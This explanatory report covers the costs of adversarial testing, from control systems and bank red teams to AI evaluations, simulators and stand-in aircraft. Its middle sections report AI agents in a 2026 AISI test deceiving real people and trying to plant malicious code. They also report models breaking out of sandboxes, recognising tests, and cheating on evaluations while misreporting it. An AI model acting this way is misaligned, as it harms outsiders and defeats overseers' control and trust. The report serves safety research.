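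Even a small amount of traffic can cause trouble if it contains messages the controller doesn't normally receive, and scanning tools send many of these. Programmers wrote the controller's software for one purpose, and a mistake in how it handles an unusual message may go unnoticed for years because no other machine on the network ever sends one.

Duggan therefore recommends collecting the same information without sending anything to the live system. Testers can read the network equipment's records of what is connected, trace the cables, or listen to existing traffic. They can look up each program's version in a public list of known flaws, and run their scans on a duplicate system. Operators must know about the test, and if the process can be run by hand, someone who can do so must be present.

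These precautions make the test less realistic. Testers can still find most of the known flaws, but they can't learn whether operators who have been warned would otherwise have noticed an intruder. They can carry out a real attack on a duplicate system, but somebody has to pay for the duplicate and keep it identical to the original. The Pentagon has the same problem with weapons that contain such controllers, and DOT&E funded Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide for Cyber Assessment of Industrial Control Systems Field Devices* (2017), which includes methods for testing them safely.

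Repairing a flaw can also be dangerous. NIST describes a security patch at NASA that required a restart, which led to a fire in a large engineering oven and destroyed spacecraft hardware. The restart also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

### Live attacks on European banks

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required selected financial firms to let a red team attack their live systems, normally at least every three years. These "threat-led penetration tests" target the production systems behind critical functions such as payments. Much of the method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018. Specialists first work out who would be likely to attack the firm and how. The red team then spends at least 12 weeks imitating those attackers, while a typical military exercise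 lasts a week or two.

The bank's ordinary defenders don't know about the test, so it can show whether they notice an intruder. A small control team inside the bank does know, and is the main safeguard against disruption. It assesses the risks beforehand, agrees limits with the red team, monitors the attack and can suspend it. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it some access so it can continue. This saves time and can let the red team skip a step that might damage a live system.

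DORA also requires testers to have professional indemnity insurance, which can pay for some of the damage but doesn't prevent it. Firms have to control the risk to themselves, their business partners and the wider financial sector. Controlling the risk is hardest when a bank relies on a cloud company that also serves hospitals or shops, because those customers haven't agreed to a test. If a test could harm those customers, the cloud company can arrange a single pooled test for several financial firms.

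As in military exercises, a red team that isn't allowed to cause real disruption can't show how well the bank would recover from it. Banks generally keep their test results confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often the tests cause an outage.

All these safeguards depend on the red team respecting the agreed limits. *Risk Based Scoping of Adversary Centric Security Testing*, by Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues, defines this kind of testing as imitating an attacker "within a defined environment". The consultants at the gas company left that environment through carelessness, and an AI agent may leave it because it has found a promising route to its goal.

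### AISI's test of July 2026

This happened in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated from AISI's other systems. But AISI had given them access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests.

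Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Most were part of one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. It also tried to trick other people, and their AI coding tools, into running harmful code.

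On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the test as it ran.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects. The incident still made work for GitHub, which hosts the software project and had to help remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

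AISI names several contributing factors. The agent was persistent, and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because the agent also broke the limits in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told it to use the open internet only to download tools, or not to deceive people. AISI had previously judged the risk of internet access acceptable, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

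### How often would this happen again?

About 8% of the runs (10 of 122) went beyond the test's scope, but that overall rate is a poor forecast because the rate varied between models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

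The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so one unusual run could have led to several others. Internet access made this possible, so it weakened the experiment as well as endangering outsiders.

The other five models did nothing unsanctioned, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model that misbehaved in 28% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of behaving properly in all nine. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

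It is also unclear what the agents believed. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that the people were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers.

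### Agents that escaped and agents that had access

AISI's agents stayed inside the sandbox and misused a connection that AISI had given them. Two other incidents disclosed that summer are easy to confuse with this one.

In July, an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites this breach as an early example of how strong capabilities and loss of control can make each other more dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) contrasts "sandbox breakouts" at OpenAI and Anthropic with AISI's decision to allow internet access.

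Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Irregular, the outside partner whose tests of token budgets and of GPT-6 Astra were discussed earlier, built all of the tests involved. "Breakout" is the wrong word for these cases because a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it had a better reason than AISI's agents to think that its targets weren't real.

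Each of these problems needs a different remedy. If an agent escapes, the tester needs stronger isolation. If somebody left a connection open by mistake, a program that tries to reach an outside address before each run could catch the error in seconds. If the tester allowed the connection, someone has to decide whether the test needs it.

Such mistakes are also easy to miss afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found no further cases as serious as the first four. At one minute each, the flagged transcripts would have taken people more than 150,000 hours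 to read, so Anthropic had little choice but to rely on a model to check for misconduct by other versions of itself.

### What does isolation take away?

Internet access lets a tester see what an agent can do with the tools and information a real attacker would have. Without it, an agent may fail because it can't download an ordinary program, and the tester will underestimate the threat. But more capable models are harder to test safely, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* points out, so the tests that most need realism are also the most dangerous to run on the open internet.

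Testers can reduce this conflict by copying common tools onto a local server, since AISI allowed internet access mainly for downloads. But a local server can't reproduce everything an attacker might do, such as use a software flaw published that morning or write to an employee of the target company. AISI's most alarming finding was that an agent would deceive a real person without being told to, and testers couldn't have discovered that on a range with no people in it.

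Järviniemi and colleagues later reproduced much of this behaviour in simulation, without putting outsiders at risk. AISI could probably have found it that way from the start if it had thought to include a software maintainer in the range. But somebody has to think of including such a person beforehand. An open connection can expose behaviour that nobody anticipated, though it may harm real people.

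Switching off the developers' filters is a separate decision. A tester who leaves them on may learn more about the filters than about the model, so there is a good case for switching them off in an isolated range. A tester who needs the live internet could keep them on. AISI switched the filters off and allowed live internet access, a combination that, by its own account, the public can't get. The test was a fair way to estimate the abilities of an attacker who had got past the filters, but a poor guide to what ordinary users could do.

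Better instructions would help but aren't enough. Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them passwords that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. In its October follow-up to the incident, AISI (2026) similarly concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

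### What did safer testing cost?

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI could now resume most of its evaluation work, though it described this as only the first phase.

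AISI hasn't published the cost of these changes. Several of its teams worked on them with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and the announcement came about nine weeks after the incident. If ten people worked on the changes for two months at \$15,000 each per month, the rate assumed in the earlier budget for a cyber range, the total would be \$300,000. That is \$2,500 per run if AISI made only 120 runs under the new system, or \$250 if it made 1,200. Paying someone to watch each run would cost far more than running the model. Automatic monitoring should be cheaper, but someone still has to be available when it raises an alarm.

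The cost of going without these protections is harder to estimate because it depends on rare, serious harm. If each run with unsanctioned actions had a 1% chance of causing \$1 million in damage, ten such runs would have an expected cost of \$100,000, or about \$820 for each of the 122 runs in the test. Most of that cost would fall on outsiders, so a tester who considered only the institute's own budget would spend too little on containment.

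AI companies have also moved towards testing offline. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this change in October, after Claude exploited injection flaws (weaknesses that let an attacker insert commands into a program's input) and submitted a form without authorisation. In the same month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing its strongest models.

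OpenAI tested the new barriers by having its most capable models attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences and resumed training. It was much better to find these weaknesses in a deliberate test than through another break-in, but a more capable model may find others, so OpenAI will have to keep repeating these tests.

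Isolation makes new results harder to compare with old ones, as updates to a range do, unless testers rerun the older models under the new restrictions.

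## What gets used up when the system under test is software?

Unlike a drone, a language model does not wear out under attack, and a tester can load an identical copy at any time.

Some systems, however, do change under testing. One that learns from user input can also learn from an attacker's input, and an agent that keeps notes between tasks may save something an attacker planted. Testers can undo this by restoring a saved copy before each run, provided they reset everything the agent can write to.

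When the system under test is software, the test itself loses value. Its questions can leak into training data, developers can tune their systems to it, and models can come to recognise it. Calling this "wear" is only an analogy, because a test loses value only when information about it reaches the developer or the model, whereas metal fatigues whether or not anyone learns anything from the flight. The two kinds of wear also tend to bias results in opposite directions, since a worn drone performs worse than a new one, while a system usually scores higher than it should on a worn-out test.

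### Leaked test items

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include published tests and their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question from one of 20 public benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the complete question and the reference answer both matched.

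Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. A test that is nearly useless for one model can therefore still be fairly informative about another.

When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, ERNIE leaked 85% of the items but got about 97% of the others right, which is close to its overall score of 98.6%. It may be good at these questions, or it may have seen the others too without reproducing them word for word, and researchers can no longer use the test to tell which.

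In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much leaked information raises a score. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an invented fact that the task didn't reveal, so a model that hadn't seen the fact could only guess. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on the same tasks.

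Training on the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from about 25%. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, and changing their structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each fact appeared 64 times in training, and a different number of repetitions would probably have changed the result, so nobody can use these figures to correct another model's score.

Leaks can make a model seem more dangerous than it is, as when it has seen the solution to a hacking challenge, or safer, as when it has learned to refuse a published list of attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers can also tune a model's answers to a published judge, which raises the score without making the model more robust.

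### Tuning a defence to a test

A developer can overfit to a test without seeing any of its items, because the scores give some information about the correct answers. Suppose a test contains 1,000 messages, half of them attacks, and a developer submits 100 filters that sort messages at random. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses the verdicts of the filters that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 by taking the majority verdict on each message. The combined filter will score about 60% on the test but only 50% on new messages. Picking the best of the 100 filters instead would have produced a false gain of about four points.

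For $m$ filters and a much larger number $n$ of test items, the false gain from voting is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the general result. The error grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{(\ln m)/n}$ if the developer chooses all $m$ defences before seeing any scores, but it can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{m/n}$ if the developer uses earlier scores to design later defences. In the second case, testing ten times as many defences may require ten times as many items to keep the error the same. Adding random noise to each reported score reduces the number of items needed from roughly $m$ to roughly $\sqrt m$, ignoring smaller factors.

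*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a "reusable holdout" that reveals even less. The developer has one set of items for practice, and the tester keeps another set private. If a defence gets similar scores on both, the tester confirms only that the scores agree. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the tester reports the private score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the tester has to collect new items.

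The researchers simulated an analyst who tried to predict random labels from 10,000 meaningless measurements. The analyst repeatedly checked the measurements against a private set of 10,000 items, then combined 500 of them into one rule. The rule scored more than 63% on the private set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout prevented this error, but its reported scores could be off by up to four points.

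A mathematical guarantee requires many more private items. The table shows how many a tester needs to measure 100 defences to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all 100 measurements are that accurate. The figure for the reusable holdout is based on a budget of ten.

| Method | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Developer chooses all 100 defences in advance | 415 |
| Tester uses a fresh set for each defence | 41,500 |
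| Reusable holdout, with the 2015 guarantee | About 14 million |

The guarantee is very cautious, and the simulation worked with looser settings that the guarantee doesn't cover. Even so, a red team that needs proof should write fresh items unless it expects to test tens of thousands of defences.

Overfitting also happens in practice. Kaggle, which runs data analysis competitions, scores entries repeatedly on one test set and then once on an unused set. According to the 2014 paper, a comparison of the two scores often reveals significant overfitting.

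*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides more recent evidence from coding agents. It repeated MaxxBench, an experiment that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the new versions were harder. To separate the effects of difficulty and familiarity, researchers would need a model that had never trained on either version or anything like them.

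*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using other tests. Models tuned for SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, did much better on it than the models they were based on, but generally no better on two other sets of coding tasks.

Defences against hidden instructions also tend to do worse on new attacks than on fixed ones, as described earlier. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that most defences that had blocked a fixed set of attacks did worse on new ones. The gap doesn't measure overfitting alone, because the new attacks may also be stronger.

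### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

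Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether models do so unprompted or act on that recognition. Their transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's private traffic.

Recognition distorts a result only if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it suspects a test in 80% of test tasks and 20% of real ones, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.4%, while users experience 1.6%. For a model that suspected a test equally often in both settings, the two rates would match. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be partly like this. In LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, researchers who read some of the model's 2,544 runs on biology tasks found that it constantly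 referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test changed how safely the models behaved. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both findings could be right, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that an outside evaluator, having done the testing, declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

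### Models that cheat

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which used capture-the-flag challenges. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a route the test shouldn't allow.

AISI used another language model to review each run. All five models tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

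| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. The rates are for attempted cheating, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in its published results. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how developers train their models.

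When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

A test is easier to cheat on once its answers are public. Chivers reported for Semafor in August 2026 that Kimi K3 got out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online. Unless someone reads the log, a model that looks up an answer can get the same score as one that works it out.

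AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing, which slows its work. Reading all 475 of GPT-5.4's runs at 20 minutes each would take about 158 hours and cost about \$24,000 at the \$150 an hour assumed earlier. A tester who only wants to avoid inflated scores can save money by reading just the successful runs, but failed runs can also contain behavior that matters. In one accidentally unsolvable task, a model tried to reach AISI's own testing infrastructure from outside, and AISI says it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

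### What the remedies cost

Keeping test items private prevents most leaks, but somebody has to write the items and check that they are fair. OpenAI's experience with coding tests suggests how much work this takes. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 public problems to produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that OpenAI published in August 2024. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that all the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some problems. At least six engineers had also reviewed each of 138 difficult problems and found serious faults in 59% of them.

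OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

These three rounds took at least 7,355 reviews, which would have cost about \$550,000 at half an hour each and \$150 an hour. OpenAI now recommends neither test. Many of the problems came from faulty tasks rather than leaks, but a private test needs the same checks. OpenAI calls privately written tests "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Outsiders also can't inspect a private test for faults, and a tester who runs it on a company's servers may reveal the items to that company.

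Regularly replacing test items limits the damage from a leak, because the leaked items soon drop out of use. Singh's results suggest that rewording old items isn't enough, so testers have to change the information a model could have memorised. New items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so testers have to rerun some older models after every update, as they do with a cyber range.

Limiting feedback costs little money, but it conflicts with a main purpose of adversarial testing. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that stays accurate despite repeated submissions and worked well on real entries from a Kaggle competition. A competitor can manage with a score, but an engineer fixing a security flaw needs to know which attack got through. The red team can share one set of attacks in full for repairs and keep another private for the final measurement, but it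 then has to prepare both sets, and the private one has to include different kinds of attack, not just different wording.

More realistic settings make a test harder to recognise, but testers can easily leave clues. In April 2026, AISI described an agent in an isolated environment that worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite initial countermeasures. Removing such clues takes engineering time. Giving agents access to the open internet adds realism with little effort, but in AISI's July test it also let them act against real people.

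Testers can instead start from real conversations, as OpenAI did when it replayed them with a new model. This requires access to users' data and care with their privacy. It also may not remove every clue that the model is being tested. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, and the earlier messages still affected how test-like the conversations seemed. Conversations originally held with Claude looked more like real use to every family of models, whichever model wrote the replacements.

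Researchers have also tried to directly suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. An outside tester can do this only with access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

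## How far can simulation, stand-ins and stopping rules cut cost and wear?

Testers can run some attacks on a simulation or a cheaper stand-in instead of the real machine, and they can stop once they would learn little from further runs. The savings depend mainly on how well results from the simulation or stand-in predict results on the real machine.

### Searching for a crash in simulation

The Department of Defense recommends only one further reading on adversarial testing, *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018). In its experiment, a program searches for street conditions in which a simulated self-driving car crashes or nearly crashes, and nobody plays an enemy.

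The car drives down a one-way street between parked vehicles. A pedestrian steps out from between two of them, crosses as far as the left lane and turns back. Sixteen settings can change, including the colours and models of five vehicles, the pedestrian's clothes and walking speed, and whether there is fog. Colours matter because the car uses a neural network to find people and vehicles in camera images, and it may miss them in some combinations of colour and background.

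Even with four values for each of the three continuous settings, there are about 31 billion combinations. The researchers began with a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of values from different settings occurs at least once. Each test fixes all 16 settings and covers 120 pairs, so 47 tests were enough to cover all 2,562. The list must include a white car in fog, but it may not include a white car in fog with a pedestrian in black.

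The researchers then needed a score for each run, because "crashed" or "didn't crash" gives a search nothing to follow. They wrote the safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at each moment. A program can then calculate by how much a run met or broke the requirement. For the simple requirement that the distance $d(t)$ to the nearest obstacle must always exceed $d_0$, the score is

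$$\min_t d(t)-d_0$$

If the limit is half a metre and the car never comes within three metres of anything, the run scores 2.5. If the pedestrian then walks slightly faster and the score drops to 0.5, the change brought the car closer to a crash. The requirement in the experiment also included speed, so a slow collision scored just below zero and a fast one far below.

Tuncali and colleagues searched with simulated annealing, which makes random changes, keeps those that improve the result and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. They looked for scores close to zero, which meant near misses and very slow collisions, rather than the lowest scores, which meant the worst crashes. Their car crashed easily, and engineers learn little from some crashes, such as when a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop. A slightly better car might have avoided a collision that scored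 close to zero.

In one of the 47 tests, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. The search kept the colours and changed the positions and walking speed until the same mistake caused a rear-end collision.

The researchers compared this method with two others, running 20 trials of 200 simulations for each. The covering array followed by annealing came closest to the boundary on average, the covering array followed by random changes came second, and purely random tests came last. The comparison took 12,000 simulated drives, which would not have been feasible with a real car.

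The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The car had a camera but no radar or laser sensor, the researchers wrote its simple controller themselves, and they didn't check any simulated crash against a real one.

### Simulators that learn from video

Many newer simulators, often called world models, learn from recorded video how a scene changes when a vehicle or robot acts. The system under test receives a generated image and chooses an action, and the simulator then generates the next image. This saves engineers from building every street or kitchen by hand, but the simulator can generate events that would never happen.

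Such a simulator is probably most reliable in scenes like those in its training videos. About 98% of the real driving clips used to train *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a driving simulator, showed few or no people. To cover more dangerous events, the developers added hazard videos from an AI video generator and clips from a conventional simulator in which they disturbed how the car or a nearby vehicle drove. They checked the AI-generated videos by hand, but the model may have learned any mistakes they missed.

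*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares how driving software responds to real and generated images. The software made the same decision to go or stop on 99.0% of frames, and its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres. However, the other road users in this simulator follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so it can't include an attacker who reacts to the car, for instance by braking whenever the car tries to overtake.

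*RoboWorld* (2026) used simulation to reproduce a public real-world ranking of eight robot policies, the programs that control the robots, with a correlation of 0.989. This took 100 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. At an assumed \$3 an hour, the comparison would cost \$300, enough to pay a technician for only a few hours of resetting real objects on a table.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each with 90 sessions. This test was probably easier, because the simulator was given each session's actions and only had to predict what would follow. If those actions came from the real robot, the experiment didn't save any physical runs.

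These tests all covered ordinary tasks. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) comes closest to adversarial testing. The researchers edited simulated scenes to add hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour. In one scene, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand while reaching for it. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props, they saw the predicted unsafe behaviour. A video simulator can therefore find real hazards without endangering anyone, but to learn how many it missed, the researchers would also have to rebuild scenes that looked safe.

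### Good rankings but wrong success rates

A high correlation between policies doesn't mean that the simulated success rates are right. *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes automatically, gives these results for stacking dishes:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.883, and the simulator correctly put GR00T last. But its estimate of how often π0 drops a plate was wrong by 66 percentage points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found the opposite error, with scores slightly higher in simulation than in reality. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every simulator.

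Even the rankings can be wrong. *PolaRiS* (2025) tested a video model on a wide range of scenes and found that it clearly misranked robot policies. That comparison came from the developers of PolaRiS, a competing simulator, and SimFoundry's developers later reported that most policies did poorly in it. Video models have also improved since 2025, but a buyer should still want agreement figures from someone who didn't build the simulator.

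Adversarial testing makes these errors more serious. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. A search for crashes does both by design, because it moves towards whatever lowers the score, including a modelling error that makes a pedestrian vanish for half a second.

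Suppose a car would crash on the road in one scenario in 1,000, and the simulator reproduces all of those crashes but also shows a crash in 1% of safe scenarios. About 91% of the simulated crashes would then be false, and testers would have to stage 11 of them, on average, to confirm one real crash. At \$10,000 per physical run, that would cost \$110,000. Missed crashes are worse, because testers who stage only the crashes the simulator shows won't find them.

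### From foam aircraft to the X-62A

A surrogate platform avoids some of these errors because it flies or drives in the real world. The Department of Defense suggests starting with simulated physics, moving to a cheap drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft the software is meant for. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply the position and speed data the software needs to make decisions. Without common interfaces between the software and the aircraft, engineers would have to rewrite the software at each step.

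The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI software first flew it in December 2022, with safety pilots on board to take over. By September 2023, when it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Changing software that quickly would be hard to justify on a new airframe whose faults engineers didn't yet understand.

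Testing on a stand-in reveals only the faults it shares with the final aircraft. Suppose the software has 20 faults and each takes five flights to find and fix. Flights cost \$10,000 on the real drone and \$100 on a foam aircraft. If 12 of the faults also show up on the foam aircraft, flight costs fall from \$1 million to \$406,000, before counting the cost of fitting out the foam aircraft. These 12 might include accepting false position signals or failing to turn back when the radio link drops. The other eight might depend on the real drone's speed, antennas or cameras. The Department of Defense acknowledges that a stand-in may differ too much from the final platform for every result to carry over, and that good stand-ins need investment and specialist staff, but it gives no prices.

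Surrogates also move wear from one machine to another. This clearly helps when the surrogate is a foam aircraft, which costs little to replace. The benefit is less clear with the X-62A, because the Air Force has only one, or with a QF-16, because the stock of converted fighters is limited.

### How many physical runs can a simulator replace?

A tester can get more from an imperfect simulator by running some scenarios both ways. Suppose the tester picks $n$ scenarios at random and runs each one physically and in simulation, then simulates others until there are $N$ simulated runs in all. Let $F$ be the physical result and $G$ the simulated one. The estimate of the average physical result is

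$$\bar F_n+\beta\left(\bar G_N-\bar G_n\right)$$

The bracket measures how much harder or easier the $n$ scenarios were than usual in simulation. If they were harder, the physical results are probably too low as well, and the estimate corrects for this. A simulator that always scores 30 points too low doesn't affect the estimate, because the error is in both simulated averages and cancels out.

The number $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. The best choice is $r\sigma_F/\sigma_G$, where $r$ is the correlation between physical and simulated results from the same scenario and the $\sigma$s are their standard deviations. The variance of the estimate is then

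$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{n}\left(1-r^2+r^2\,\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

Let $R=N/n$ be the number of simulated runs per physical run. For a given precision, $n$ has to be proportional to $1-r^2+r^2/R$. If a physical run costs $c_1$ and a simulated one $c_2$, each physical run with its share of simulations costs $c_1+Rc_2$. The total cost is therefore proportional to

$$\left(1-r^2+\frac{r^2}{R}\right)(c_1+Rc_2)$$

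When we multiply this out, only two terms depend on $R$: $(1-r^2)c_2R$, which grows with it, and $r^2c_1/R$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best ratio is

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_1r^2}{c_2(1-r^2)}}$$

*Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky, 2026) gives the general rule for any number of models, which reduces to this formula for two.

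The table applies it to a physical run that costs \$10,000, with either a \$1 simulation or a \$1,000 flight on a surrogate aircraft. The last two columns are percentages of what physical runs alone would require for the same precision.

| Cheap run | $r$ | Cheap runs per physical run | Physical runs needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 simulation | 0.9 | 206 | 19% | 20% |
| \$1 simulation | 0.5 | 58 | 75% | 76% |
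| \$1,000 surrogate | 0.9 | 6.5 | 31% | 52% |
| \$1,000 surrogate | 0.5 | 1.8 | 89% | 105% |

A programme that needed 100 physical runs could manage with about 20 if the correlation between simulated and physical results were 0.9, but would still need about 75 if it were 0.5. In either case, physical runs account for nearly all the cost, so making the simulation free would save little, and raising the correlation would save much more.

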